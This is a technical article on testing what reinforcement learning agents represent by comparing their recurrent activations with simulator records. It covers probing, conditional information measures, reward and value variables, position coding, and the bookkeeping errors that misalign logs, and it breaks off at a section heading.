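# Testing what an agent represents by comparing its activations with simulator records

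## What is compared, and what "represents" can mean

In reinforcement learning, an agent is a neural network that learns by trial and error to choose actions in an environment to collect reward. The environment is often a simulator, a program such as a video game or a grid world with food in it. For every run, a researcher can then record the activation of each unit in the network, a single number, at each time step, along with what happened in the simulator, such as where the agent stood, whether food was in view, and what reward it received. Comparing the two records is a way to find out what the network keeps track of while it acts. The comparison is easy to run but also easy to read too much into, because "this unit represents food" can mean several things, and good evidence for one of them may be no evidence for another.

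Every time step runs the same way. The simulator holds a full state $s_t$, which fixes everything about the world at that moment, including the contents of places the agent has never visited. The agent receives an observation $o_t$, usually a small part of that state. A recurrent network combines the observation with its hidden state $h_{t-1}$, the vector of activations carried over from the step before. The result is a new hidden state, and from it a probability for each possible action:

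$$o_t = O(s_t), \qquad h_t = f(h_{t-1}, o_t), \qquad a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid h_t)$$

The simulator applies the action $a_t$, moves to $s_{t+1}$, and the loop repeats. (Many agents also receive their last action and reward as inputs, which makes no difference to the argument.)

The network has no direct access to $s_t$. If a cow is outside the agent's view, $o_t$ does not include it, so any information about the cow in $h_t$ must come from earlier observations or from regularities that held throughout training, such as cows living on grass. A network without recurrent connections has no $h_{t-1}$, so its activations depend only on the current observation. In a recurrent network, if the cow left the view ten steps ago, $h_t$ may still differ from what it would have been had there never been a cow. To check this, a researcher needs simulator ground truth, meaning values taken from $s_t$ and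 not from $o_t$. A logged quantity of this kind, such as "food in view" or the agent's coordinates, is an event variable. The researcher compares it with either a unit (one component of a layer, with one activation per step) or a pattern across many units.

### Why a simulator gives better access than an animal

The method descends from neuroscience. *Advantages, Pitfalls, and Developments of All Optical Interrogation Strategies of Microcircuits*, a review of recording techniques, traces the history from recordings of single nerve fibres, through David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel's work on the visual cortex of anaesthetised cats in the 1960s, to implanted electrodes that record activity while an animal moves. John O'Keefe recorded from moving rats and found cells that fire when the animal is in a particular place. He shared the 2014 Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine with May-Britt and Edvard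 Moser for discovering "cells that constitute a positioning system in the brain", according to the award citation as reported in *The 2014 Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine* (Burgess, 2014). The evidence for such a cell comes from comparing a record of its firing with a record of the rat's position. An analysis of a simulated agent likewise compares the agent's activations with the simulator's records.

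A simulated agent gives better records than an animal, both of neural activity and of the world. An electrode reaches a limited number of cells, and the experimenter has limited control over which ones. The essay *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* lists, as the first advantage of studying artificial networks, that a researcher can record every neuron's response to as many stimuli as desired, and it notes that recordings over millions of stimuli are not unusual. With a rat, the experimenter has to track the animal from outside and can only estimate what it saw. In a simulator, the agent's position is a pair of numbers in memory, and the observation is the exact array that entered the network. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues, 2025) lists low statistical power, the high cost of data and limited experimental control among the practical problems of neuroscience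 that simulation can ease.

A simulator also lets researchers do things that no animal experiment can match. If they freeze the network's weights and fix the random numbers, they can rerun an episode and record a layer left out the first time. They can also rebuild a scene with the same arena, position and hidden state, but without the cow.

Researchers have full access to the simulator in principle, but they can compare activations only with the variables they log. Simmons-Edler and colleagues could not log the exact locations of all the trees, rocks and lakes in their arenas, which limited what they could find out about navigation by landmarks.

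### Two agents

*Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018) describes a DeepMind agent trained to play Capture the Flag in a modified version of the video game Quake III Arena. Two teams each try to carry the other's flag back to their own base, on randomly generated maps. A game lasts five minutes, or 4,500 steps at 15 steps a second. At each step the agent receives a first-person colour image of 84 by 84 pixels, which includes its flag status, and picks one of 540 combinations of turning, moving, jumping and tagging opponents. The agent has two recurrent cores, both LSTMs. The fast core updates its hidden state at every step, and the slow core updates every τ steps, where τ starts between 5 and 20 and changes during training. The slow core's output serves as a running forecast for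 the fast core, and the training objective penalises departures from that forecast. The agent can also write to and read from an external memory. For the comparison, Jaderberg and colleagues took 200 yes-or-no facts from the game engine, which the network was not trained to report. These facts answer 40 questions about the game, each at five time offsets from 20 frames in the past to 20 frames in the future. Examples are whether the agent has the flag, whether it saw its teammate recently and whether it will soon be in the opponents' base.

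The ForageWorld agent lives on a grid of 96 by 96 squares, which Simmons-Edler and colleagues adapted from an existing benchmark called Craftax. It sees the 9 by 11 squares around it, about one per cent of the arena, and also receives its own inventory and levels of health, food, water and energy. Its food is cows, which appear at fixed places, wander, and run out locally as the agent eats them, so it has to leave a patch and come back later. Lakes never run dry. Predators appear near the food and chase the agent when it is in their line of sight. Each episode takes place in a new arena and nearly always ends with the agent's death. The reward at each step starts from 0.1, gains 0.1 for each of the four levels above five and loses 0.1 for each one below five. By this formula, the reward is still 0.3 when one level is low and the other three are high, although the paper describes it as positive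 only when all four are high. The network's memory is a single recurrent layer of 512 units, and its hidden state is used to compute both the choice of action and an estimate of future reward. The baseline version also has an auxiliary loss, an extra training objective that trains the network to output its position relative to where it started. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan, 2026), a later article with the same title as the original paper, describes this as the one change made to a standard agent to suit the task. It matters for any claim about position, since the network was trained directly to output position. At every step the researchers logged the hidden state, the action and a list of simulator variables, including whether a cow was on screen.

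### Four claims

Suppose one of the 512 units tends to be more active when a cow is on screen. Does the agent represent cows? Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, a review by philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists, sort the existing answers into three levels. At the lowest, a representation is any internal state that carries information about something; at the next, the information must also be relevant to the system's goals or in a format the system could use; at the highest, the system must actually use it. They decline to name one level as correct, on the grounds that different research projects need different ones. For an agent with memory, it helps to separate four claims:

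1. A unit or pattern varies with the event.
2. The event can be decoded from the activations on new episodes.
3. The activations carry more about the event than the current observation does.
4. The agent uses that information.

Variation is purely statistical. If $x$ is 1 when a cow is on screen and 0 otherwise, the claim is that the unit's activations have a different distribution in the two cases. This sense of "represents" is so permissive that, as Baker and colleagues point out, it makes a person's heart rate a representation of their excitement. It also leaves the content open. Cells in the primary visual cortex respond to edges, and on this reading they represent an edge in the image, a boundary between two objects and a scrap of texture, all at once. The cow unit's activations might equally vary with grass, the number of moving things in view, or whether the agent is about to eat.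 This sense of "represents" allows no error either. If the unit also becomes active near certain rocks, it carries information about "cow or rock", and there are no grounds at this level for calling the rock response a mistake.

Decoding requires more, because the relation has to hold on data that weren't used to find it. A researcher fits a probe, a small and usually linear model that predicts the event from the activations, on some episodes and tests it on others. The separate test is needed because a probe with hundreds of inputs can fit its training data well even when the activations carry no information about the event. The choice of test data also matters. *Interpreting encoding and decoding models* (Kriegeskorte and Douglas, 2018) gives the example of a decoder that distinguishes one picture of a cat from one picture of a dog. It would succeed on new recordings from the retina because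 the two images differ, but that would not be evidence that the retina represents cats as a category. Testing for the category requires pictures of different cats and dogs. The equivalent for an agent is a new episode, preferably in a new arena.

If a linear probe passes that test, the information is present in a format that the next stage of the network could read in one step. If the probe fails, the information may still be present in some other format. Jaderberg and colleagues define "knowledge" by this test, so their agent has knowledge of a fact if a linear classifier can decode it accurately from the hidden state. This definition is clear and testable, but it requires much less than the ordinary meaning of "knowledge" does.

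The third claim has no level of its own in Baker and colleagues' scheme, and it is the one that memory makes interesting. In the notation of information theory it reads

$$I(x_t;\, h_t \mid o_t) > 0,$$

which means that someone who already had the current observation would still learn something about the event from the hidden state. For a network without recurrence, whose activations are a fixed function of $o_t$, the quantity is zero whatever the event. It is also zero for "a cow is on screen", since the observation settles that question. It can be positive for "there is a cow just beyond the edge of the view". The same goes for Capture the Flag, where the agent's own flag status is on the screen and a teammate's position often isn't.

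The obvious test is to compare a probe on the hidden state with a probe on the observation, but the result can mislead. Processing can't add information about the world that the inputs lacked, but it can make information far easier to extract. Baker and colleagues again use the example of the retina, whose signals contain an object's identity in a form that no linear decoder can read. A linear probe may therefore do better on the hidden state than on raw pixels even though the pixels contain the answer. That would be evidence of useful reformatting, which is easy to mistake for memory. The baseline, meaning the score reached without the trained agent's activations, has to come from a model strong enough to extract what the observation holds.

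To say that an agent uses a pattern is to make a causal claim. If the agent uses the pattern for "cow nearby", changing that pattern should change what the agent does, in the direction you would expect from its name. Kriegeskorte and Douglas include use in their definition of representation, by which activity represents something if it serves to convey that information to later stages, which use it to produce successful behaviour. The standard example in Baker and colleagues' review is a task in which a monkey judges the overall direction of a field of moving dots. Many parts of the nervous system may carry information about the motion of some of the dots, but only some of those parts need contribute to the decision. Intervening on one visual area, known as MT, changes the monkey's choices, which links that area to the judgement.

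Even a successful intervention can leave it unclear what the activations represent. Neuroscientists have known for decades that a region of the frog's brain responds to small moving dark spots and makes the frog snap at prey, but they still debate what that region represents. A failed intervention is also ambiguous, because a network may hold something in memory for an occasion that never comes, with no visible effect on behaviour.

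Each claim requires a researcher to show more than the one before, but a later claim can be true when an earlier one is false. For example, an agent that walks up to a cow on screen may well be using information about the cow (claim 4), but if its current observation already contains all of that information, claim 3 is false.

A correlation between a unit and an event, however strong, supports only the first claim. Correlations are still useful because calculating them for every pair of unit and variable takes little compute, and each correlated pair suggests testable versions of the other three claims. If these claims hold for the cow unit, a probe should still detect cows in arenas it was not fitted on, the unit's activation should stay high for a while after the cow has stepped out of view, and raising the activation artificially with no cow nearby should make the agent behave as if there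 were one.

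## Choosing the variables: resources in view, reward and position

The question "Does the agent keep track of food?" is too vague to test until a researcher picks an event variable, such as "a cow is on screen" or "distance to the nearest lake". That choice largely determines what a positive result could mean.

Before looking at any activations, it helps to write down the rule that computes the variable from the simulator's state, including the time it refers to, along with the dullest explanation that would give the same result. For "a cow is on screen", the dull explanation is that the cow is part of the observation and the network has passed it on. For "the agent has just received a reward", it may be that the reward is one of the network's inputs. If the dull explanation predicts the same score as the interesting one, careful statistics won't tell them apart, and the researcher needs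 a different variable. (Food, reward and position also tend to vary together, so each can be a rival explanation for the others.)

### Resources in and out of view

Decoding a cow on screen is a useful check that the activations and simulator records line up, but a test of memory needs a cow that the agent saw earlier and can't see now. For the ForageWorld agent, the variable could be whether the last cow it saw is to its left or right, measured only on steps with no cow in view. Successful decoding would have two rival explanations. Cows appear at fixed places, so the visible terrain may hint at where one is without any memory. And if the agent usually walks on after eating, a trace of its own last few moves is enough to predict that the cow is behind it. In that case the hidden state does hold information beyond the current observation, but the information is about the agent's direction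 of travel.

A resource can also be visible while something important about it is hidden. *Influence-aware Memory Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Suau, He and colleagues, 2019) describes a simulated warehouse robot that collects items from shelves. Each item disappears if the robot hasn't fetched it within eight steps of its appearance. The robot can see which items are waiting but not for how long, so "steps since the item appeared" is a much better test of its memory than "item present".

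### Measuring what goes beyond the sensors

Marstaller, Hintze and Adami (2012), in *The evolution of representation in simple cognitive networks*, turn this distinction into a number. Let $E$ be the state of the environment, $M$ the network's internal states and $S$ the sensor readings. They define representation as the information that $E$ and $M$ share once $S$ is known:

$$R = I(E;M\mid S) = I(E;M) - I(E;M;S)$$

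The last term is the information common to all three. With $x_t$ for $E$, $h_t$ for $M$ and $o_t$ for $S$, $R$ is the quantity $I(x_t;\, h_t \mid o_t)$ from the previous section. An equivalent form is easier to calculate with:

$$R = H(E\mid S) - H(E\mid M,S)$$

Here $H$ is entropy, the average uncertainty in bits. For outcomes with probabilities $p_i$, it equals $-\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$. So $R$ is how much reading the internal states reduces the uncertainty about the environment that remains after reading the sensors.

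Marstaller and colleagues condition on the sensors to exclude cases like a digital camera. A camera's internal state closely matches the scene, so $I(E;M)$ is large, but the light on its sensor fully determines that state. $M$ therefore provides no information about $E$ beyond what $S$ provides, and $R$ is zero.

Suppose food is equally likely to be on the left or on the right and is now out of view, with nothing else in the observation to suggest the side. The sensors leave one full bit of uncertainty. Suppose also that the internal state indicates the correct side 90 per cent of the time, whichever side that is. The uncertainty left after reading it is

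$$-0.9\log_2 0.9 - 0.1\log_2 0.1 \approx 0.47 \text{ bits},$$

so $R \approx 1 - 0.47 = 0.53$ bits. If the food is fully visible instead, the sensors leave no uncertainty, so $R = 0$, even if the internal state indicates the side perfectly.

$R$ is an average over time steps, so it can understate how well the agent remembers food that is out of view. If the food is visible on half the steps and remembered as described above on the other half, $R$ is only about 0.27 bits even though the memory is good, which is a reason to analyse the out-of-view steps separately. Accuracy can overstate how much information a probe extracts. If food is on the left 90 per cent of the time, a probe that always answers "left" is right 90 per cent of the time without extracting any information from the network.

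Marstaller and colleagues applied the measure to small simulated agents that had to catch small falling blocks and avoid large ones. The blocks fell diagonally, and each agent had four upward-looking sensors with a gap in the middle, so most sensor readings were ambiguous between a small and a large block. The world had 1,600 possible states. The researchers reduced these to four yes-or-no facts: whether any sensor was active, whether the block was to the left or right, whether it was large, and which way it was moving. They then ran each agent, logged its 16 nodes alongside the world, counted how often each combination occurred, and computed $R$ for each fact separately. (The sensors settle the first fact by themselves, so by the definition its $R$ at the same time step is zero for any network.)

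They also varied the time offset. On average, the internal states contained more information about the world one update earlier than about the present. The amount peaked at two updates earlier and then fell. They suggest this is because an agent needs at least two time steps to tell which way a block is moving. Testing only the present state of the world would have underestimated how much information the networks contained.

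A high $R$ doesn't guarantee good performance. The researchers evolved two kinds of network in simulation, with 200 runs of each. Across the runs, $R$ and success at the task had a correlation of 0.55 for networks built from logic gates. For artificial neural networks the correlation was −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Counting combinations works for 16 nodes with two states each, but not for a hidden state of 512 continuous values, where almost every combination occurs only once. For a large network, a researcher can use a probe to get a lower bound on the information the activations hold about the food, because the probe's answers can't contain more of it than the activations it reads. In the left-or-right example, a probe that is right 90 per cent of the time on each side, on new episodes with the food out of view, shows that the activations hold at least 0.53 bits.

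### Rebuilding the unseen part of a screen

Suau and colleagues tested whether an agent remembers things out of view by using a decoder that had to draw them. In their main example, the agent controls the traffic lights at a simulated junction and sees only the cars inside a box around the junction. The lights take six seconds to change, so the agent has to anticipate arrivals. Some cars leave the box, drive around a loop and come back 32 time steps later. To turn the light green in time, the agent needs some record of when they left.

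The network has two parallel branches. One has no memory and processes the whole current observation. The other is recurrent and receives only part of it. After training the agent, Suau and colleagues collected screens and activations. They then trained a decoder to draw the full screen, including everything outside the box, from the outputs of the two branches. They call the result a "fair reconstruction" and conclude that the network can remember how many cars left the junction and when, although they had not trained it to output this.

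The design is good because it guarantees that the event variable is hidden. However, the only evidence is an example image and a video, with no measured error, and much of the screen is easy to draw without the agent's memory. The roads, for example, never move, so the decoder can learn them from its training data. Only the cars outside the box test memory. A score could compare the decoder's error on those cars with the error of a decoder that receives only the branch without memory.

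A second analysis in the same work compares a visible variable with a hidden one. The agent played the Atari game Breakout with half the frames blacked out at random. Suau and colleagues looked for the directions in each branch's activations that correlated best with the two variables. In the recurrent branch, they found four clusters matching the ball's four possible directions of movement, which can't be determined from a single frame. Activations in the branch without memory varied with the number of bricks destroyed, which is visible in any frame that isn't black. This is consistent with the recurrent branch mainly storing information missing from the current frame, although the evidence is again a pair of plots.

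### Three quantities called reward

"The agent represents reward" could refer to reward just received, reward expected, or the difference between what the agent expected and what it got. Let $r_t$ be the reward at step $t$, and let $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, be the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. The return is the discounted sum of rewards from now on. The value of a state is the return to expect from it, and the prediction error compares successive estimates of value:

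$$G_t = \sum_{k\ge 0}\gamma^k r_{t+k}, \qquad V(s_t) = \mathbb{E}[G_t \mid s_t], \qquad \delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

The three come apart most clearly when food gives a reward of 1 and nothing follows it:

| Situation | Reward received | Value beforehand | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected food arrives | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Unexpected food arrives | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Expected food fails to arrive | 0 | 1 | −1 |

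A researcher who records only the first situation can't distinguish a unit that follows reward from one that follows value. The researcher also needs episodes in which food appears unexpectedly or fails to appear when expected.

For reward just received, the first check is whether the network takes it as an input. If it does, decoding it is no more informative than decoding food in view. Even without that input, the observation may contain enough information to compute the reward. In ForageWorld, the reward is a formula over four bodily levels, all of which the agent observes.

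A network can also carry information about reward without being trained on it. In *Light-weight probing of unsupervised representations for Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, GX-Chen and colleagues (2022) trained image encoders on recorded Atari play without the games' rewards, then fitted linear probes to predict whether a reward occurred in a given state. Averaged over nine games, the probes reached F1 scores of roughly 53 to 68 out of 100, depending on the training recipe (F1 combines the share of predicted rewards that were real with the share of real rewards that the probe found). Presumably the encoders had captured objects and events on the screen that tend to accompany points. Zhang and colleagues wanted to predict, with little computation, which encoders would later help an agent learn, and the reward scores did correlate with later performance. But because reward probes can work on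 encoders trained without rewards, their success on a trained agent is weak evidence that the agent learned anything about reward as such.

Expected reward has a different trap. Many agents compute their value estimate as a weighted sum of the activations in one layer, plus a constant:

$$\hat v_t = w^\top h_t + b$$

A linear probe trained to predict $\hat v_t$ from $h_t$ can copy $w$ and $b$ and reach zero error. This holds for any network of this design, including an untrained one whose value estimates are meaningless. When the target is the network's own estimate, the finding that "value is linearly decodable from the last layer" therefore follows from the architecture. The architecture does not guarantee this score if the target is the return that actually followed, or if the probe reads a separate network that has no value output. Zhang and colleagues compare predicting immediate reward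 to predicting value with a very small discount factor. At $\gamma = 0$ value equals immediate reward, so a probe for value has to use a discount factor high enough to distinguish the two.

Dumas, Laurito and colleagues looked for representations of value in agents that play Pong, in a project they describe as an initial exploration. They mostly studied an agent with two separate networks, a critic that estimates value and a policy network that chooses actions. They trained one set of probes to predict the critic's output. They trained the other set without labels, using the fact that Pong is zero-sum, so a position worth $v$ to one player is worth $-v$ to the other. They fed each position to the network from both players' points of view and trained the probe to output opposite values, with an extra term in the objective to stop it from outputting zero every time.

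The probe trained without labels found a value-like direction late in the critic. In the policy network, it found which side the ball was on and which side it was approaching. Those features also flip when the players swap places, so they satisfy the symmetry as well as value does. The labelled probes did identify value in the policy network, which would be the more interesting result because the architecture doesn't guarantee it. But Dumas and colleagues report that the critic's estimates stayed mostly even until the ball had passed the agent, so a probe could match those labels by detecting a ball behind the paddle. They computed no quantitative scores, so it's hard to say how close the resemblance to value was. A commenter on their post suggested moving the paddle so that it misses the ball by growing amounts, which would change the value without moving the ball.

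Prediction error is the easiest of the three to confuse with something else. It depends on the next state, so $h_t$ can't contain $\delta_t$, except as a guess, and the earliest place to look is $h_{t+1}$. A network also doesn't inherently need prediction error to act. Training algorithms that use it compute it outside the network to adjust the weights, and this process stops when a researcher freezes them. If a unit does follow $\delta_t$, the obvious alternative is that it follows reward, since the two are equal whenever the agent expected nothing before or after. When an expected reward doesn't arrive, an error unit should move in the opposite direction from its response to an unexpected reward, while a reward unit should stay at its resting level.

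### Position, and from where

An agent can hold the position of a lake in two quite different forms. In allocentric coordinates, the lake is at a point $q$ measured from a fixed origin, and stays there as the agent moves. In body-centred coordinates, the lake might be five steps ahead and two to the left, and those numbers change with every step and turn. If the agent is at $p_t$ and faces in direction $\theta_t$, the body-centred position is

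$$b_t = \mathrm{Rot}(-\theta_t)\,(q - p_t),$$

where $\mathrm{Rot}$ rotates a vector by the given angle. A controller that has to walk to the lake needs only $b_t$, so good navigation is no evidence for the allocentric form. If the agent always faces the same way in the recorded data, or the lake is always in the same place, the two forms can be hard to tell apart.

The agent's own position can come from adding up movements. If $m_i$ is the movement at step $i$ in body-centred terms, then

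$$p_t = p_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{t}\mathrm{Rot}(\theta_i)\,m_i .$$

An agent can track its position by adding up its own movements, which is called path integration or dead reckoning. This requires memory, but no knowledge of walls, lakes or landmarks. A probe that recovers the agent's position relative to its starting point may therefore be reading a running total of movements rather than a map. Position may also be an input, or the agent may have been trained explicitly to encode it, as the ForageWorld agent from which Simmons-Edler and colleagues decoded position was, through an auxiliary loss.

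Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, studied agents that have to reach a given point in a house they have never been in. The agents receive the goal's coordinates and their own exact position and heading relative to the start, so decoding their current position would be pointless. They have no camera or touch sensor and can learn about walls only by bumping into them. Even so, they reached the goal in 95.1 per cent of episodes, though they almost never did without memory of earlier steps.

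The choice of origin strongly affected what the agents learned. Each episode normally has its own coordinate system, centred on the agent's starting point, so the same coordinates mean a different place each time. When Wijmans and colleagues instead trained an agent in a single house with fixed coordinates, it memorised the shortest paths. It succeeded every time in that house but never in a new one.

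Since current position was an input, the researchers tested whether the memory encoded other variables, including whether the last action had caused a collision. A linear probe identified collisions with 98 per cent accuracy on held-out data, against 50 per cent for random guessing, and ten of the 3,072 memory values were enough for 96 per cent. The network has no collision sensor, but it can compare its new position with the previous one, so this result requires it to remember only one step back.

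Past position tests memory over a longer span. Wijmans and colleagues used a small non-linear network to decode from the agent's memory where it had been 100 steps earlier. In houses new to both the agent and the decoder, the average error was 1.0 metre, compared with 3.2 metres for a baseline decoder given memory states from unrelated episodes. But those unrelated states also lacked the agent's current position. Someone who knew the start, the goal and the current position could guess that the agent had recently been somewhere between the start and its current position, and beat 3.2 metres without any memory of the route. The decoder also did worse on detours, which Wijmans and colleagues take as a sign that the agent forgets them, but guessing along the direct route would produce the same errors.

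The evidence that the agent represents the layout of the house is stronger. Another decoder used the agent's final memory to draw a floor plan of the free space within 2.5 metres of its path. The researchers scored each plan by intersection over union, which is the area shared by the drawn and true free space divided by the total area that the two cover. Plans decoded from the trained agents' memories scored 32.5 per cent on average, compared with 12.5 per cent for plans decoded from the memories of an untrained network moved along the same paths. This baseline is much better because the untrained network received the same positions, so the difference must come from the effect of training on the memory. However, the decoder supplied some of the plan itself. When an agent had followed one wall, the decoder tended to add a second wall parallel to it, because houses have corridors.

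In a further experiment, a second agent began the same journey with the first agent's final memory. Its path efficiency was 85.0 per cent, where 100 means the shortest possible route, compared with 62.9 per cent for the first agent. Second agents that started with an empty memory or an untrained network's memory scored only 13 points lower than the one given the first agent's memory, so 13 points is a fairer estimate of that memory's contribution than the gap between the first and second agents. At least in houses, the memory contained information that another network could learn to use for navigation.

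The finding did not clearly hold for agents with a depth camera. On the same floor-plan test, the untrained network scored slightly higher than the trained one, 42.9 against 40.1 per cent. On another measure, accuracy averaged over free and blocked space, the trained network scored higher, 61.8 against 53.1. Wijmans and colleagues call these results inconclusive. One possible reason is that an agent that can see a wall has less need to remember it.

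*Probing for consciousness in machines* (Immertreu, Schilling and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a network can work out its position without being given it, which none of these other tests does. The researchers trained agents to find a staircase in a room of 15 by 15 squares, in a simplified version of the game NetHack. Each agent started at a random position and saw only the 5 by 5 squares around it. Probes then predicted its row and its column from its recurrent memory. Because visible walls could reveal the agent's position, the researchers excluded all positions within two squares of the edge. That left 11 possible rows and 11 possible columns, so uniform guessing would be right 9.1 per cent of the time. The best probe was right 67.4 per cent of the time. With a view of 3 by 3 squares and 13 possible rows and columns, the best probe was right 59.7 per cent of the time, against 7.7 per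 cent for guessing.

A running total of movements can't produce this result alone, because the agent doesn't know where it started. It must also have met a wall or some other clue to its position and kept count from there. The size of the effect is less certain than it appears from the figures, because Immertreu and colleagues report no untrained network for comparison, and the true guessing rate would be higher than 9.1 per cent if the agent crossed the middle of the room more often than the sides.

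Their first experiment shows how misleading a low score can be. The agent had no recurrent memory but received the entire map, with its own location marked, so every observation contained the answer. Linear probes on that network scored at most about 35 per cent in one type of room. In another, with hidden traps that teleport the agent, they scored 8.8 per cent, compared with 6.7 per cent for guessing.

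The traps would also allow a sharper test in the agents with memory. When a trap teleports an agent, its running total becomes wrong and stays wrong until the agent meets a new clue. If the memory does combine a running total with occasional clues, accuracy should drop sharply right after a jump and recover at the next wall. The published accuracies average over all steps, so they would not show this pattern.

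## Recording activations and simulator variables in step

A brief drop in accuracy after a teleport would show up only if the log pairs each hidden state with the agent's position at the same step. This pairing is mostly bookkeeping, but it needs care because an analysis with mismatched steps will usually still run and produce plausible numbers.

The procedure has four steps:

1. Freeze the weights. If the agent goes on learning during the recording, a unit that responds to cows in the first episode may respond to something else by the last. Simmons-Edler and colleagues ran their behavioural analyses with frozen weights, in arenas that they had kept out of training. Some programs also rescale each observation using a running average, which has to stop updating too.
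2. Choose the layers. The recurrent state is the obvious choice, but an earlier layer without memory makes a useful comparison. In the ForageWorld agent, one such layer encodes the observation before it reaches the 512 recurrent units. An LSTM carries two vectors from step to step, a hidden state and a "cell" state, and recording only one of them misses part of its memory.
3. At every step, write one row with the activations, the observation, the simulator variables, the action and the reward. Add the episode number, the step number within the episode and the random seed.
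4. Save enough to replay the episode: the weights, the simulator's version and settings, and the seed for every source of randomness. Some of these sources are easy to miss. The Capture the Flag agent of Jaderberg and colleagues, for example, draws a random vector at each step and computes its action from that. It is worth replaying one episode straight away to check that the new activations match the old ones.

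### Which reward belongs to which hidden state

Within a step, the reward comes last. The simulator returns $r_t$ as it moves to $s_{t+1}$, after the network has already computed $h_t$ and picked $a_t$. Suppose that eating a cow gives a reward of 1:

| Step | Observation | Hidden state | Action | Reward returned | Latest reward the hidden state can reflect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | Cow two squares away | $h_7$ | Step forward | $r_7 = 0$ | $r_6$ |
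| 8 | Cow on the next square | $h_8$ | Eat | $r_8 = 1$ | $r_7$ |
| 9 | No cow | $h_9$ | Walk on | $r_9 = 0$ | $r_8$ |

The reward of 1 is in the row for step 8, but the network computed $h_8$ before the simulator returned that reward. So $h_8$ can contain at most a prediction of the reward, and $h_9$ is the first hidden state that can reflect its actual value. A researcher pairs $h_t$ with $r_{t-1}$ to study reward just received, or with $r_t$ to study reward about to arrive.

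Simulator variables can have the same off-by-one error. In most reinforcement learning software, a single call applies the action and returns the reward, the next observation and any extra information about the world. That information describes $s_{t+1}$, so a loop that records it next to $h_t$ puts every event one row too early. Copying the variables before applying the action prevents this.

In ForageWorld, a researcher can check the offset by recomputing the reward from the four logged bodily levels and comparing it with the logged reward. The two match on every row if the offset is right, but otherwise differ whenever a level crosses the threshold of five.

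### Using time lags to find a misalignment

Where no formula is available, correlation at several time lags does a similar job. For a unit $u$ and an event variable $x$, compute

$$\rho(k) = \mathrm{corr}(u_t,\; x_{t-k})$$

for $k$ from, say, −10 to 10. A positive $k$ compares the activation with an earlier row of the event log. If the unit responds to what is on screen now and the log is correct, $\rho$ peaks at $k = 0$. If the log runs one row early, as in the faulty loop above, the peak moves to $k = 1$, and the unit appears to remember the event for a step. If the log runs one row late, the peak moves to $k = -1$ and the unit appears to foresee the event. Either result could pass for a discovery.

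A recurrent unit may peak away from $k = 0$ even when the log is aligned, since a network can respond late or anticipate. Activations in the layer without memory depend only on $o_t$, so they can't lag behind the observation. If units in that layer all peak at $k = 1$, even though they respond to different visible things, the log is shifted.

When events last a long time, a log that is one row out can be hard to notice. Suppose cows stay on screen for 20 steps on average and off screen for 80, with a fixed chance of a change at each step. If the log were one row out, a unit $u_t$ that copied this variable $x_t$ perfectly would correlate with it at $1 - 1/20 - 1/80 \approx 0.94$, which few researchers would find suspicious. Correlating the changes from one step to the next, $u_t - u_{t-1}$ and $x_t - x_{t-1}$, works better. In this example, that correlation is 1 at the correct lag and about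 −0.03 one row away.

It also helps to repeat the calculation for each half of an episode. If the program dropped a row halfway through, the peak will be at zero in the first half and somewhere else in the second.

### Where two episodes meet

Researchers usually run many copies of the simulator at once for speed, and the software restarts each copy automatically when its episode ends. Gymnasium, a widely used Python interface for such simulators, has two automatic restart modes (Towers, 2025, *Deep Dive*), and each affects the log differently.

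In same-step mode, the call that ends an episode also starts the next one. The observation it returns belongs to the new episode, and the last observation of the old one goes into a separate field. Farama Foundation's *Vector*, a documentation page for the interface, warns that the reset also overwrites the extra information for the final step, which is where logged simulator variables often come from. In ForageWorld, a log with this fault would omit the moment of death, showing an agent with one point of health left in one row and a healthy agent at the centre of the arena in the next. Versions of Gym (Gymnasium's predecessor) before 0.22 lose the final observation altogether, and PyTorch's reinforcement learning library fills the gap with a "not a number" placeholder, according to its documentation.

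In next-step mode, the current default, the final observation arrives normally. The next call ignores the agent's action and returns the first observation of the new episode. *The Value of Autoresetting* advises excluding the step with the ignored action from training. The hidden state at that step is still valid for analyzing activations, because the network processed the final observation, but any analysis that involves the action or what followed it has to leave the step out.

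When the log doesn't mark the boundary between episodes, the easiest sign of one is a sudden jump in position to the starting point. Lagged correlations also have to stay within one episode, because otherwise they pair the end of one episode with the beginning of another.

The hidden state also needs a reset, usually to zeros, and the timing depends on the mode. Many programs clear it as soon as they receive the signal that an episode has ended. This is correct in same-step mode, because the observation that comes with the signal already belongs to the new episode. In next-step mode, clearing it then is one step too early, because the network processes the old episode's final observation from a blank state and carries the result into the new episode. This error can be detected by feeding an episode's first observation to the network with a cleared hidden state and comparing the output with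 the logged $h_0$. If they differ, something has carried over from the previous episode.

### Repeated and stale records

Atari agents usually choose an action once every few frames, and the emulator repeats it in between. *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari* (Anand, Racah et al., 2019) repeated each action for four frames and gave the network a single image that combined the last two, using the brighter value of each pixel. If a program writes one row per frame, the same activations appear in four consecutive rows, and 10,000 rows contain only 2,500 different network states. A fast ball may also appear at two places in the combined image, while the game's memory holds only the later position.

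Some agents receive the last four frames together as one observation. For those agents, "beyond the current observation" has to mean beyond all four.

A slow recurrent core causes repeats inside the network. In the Capture the Flag agent, the slow core's state is

$$h^{\text{slow}}_t = h^{\text{slow}}_{\tau\lfloor t/\tau\rfloor},$$

which means that it stays constant from one multiple of $\tau$ to the next. At each update it reads the fast core's state from the step before. With $\tau = 10$, the newest observation it can reflect is therefore between one and ten steps old, and 5.5 steps old on average. A plot of correlation against lag will have a broad peak several steps from zero even if the log is perfect. A game of 4,500 steps also gives only 450 different slow states. To avoid both problems, a researcher can analyse the slow core only at the steps where it updates.

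The value of $\tau$ has to come from the saved agent, because it may not be clear from the agent's behaviour. *Perception-Prediction-Reaction Agents for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports that a related agent playing the same game performed similarly with updates every 8 or every 16 steps.

### On screen or visible

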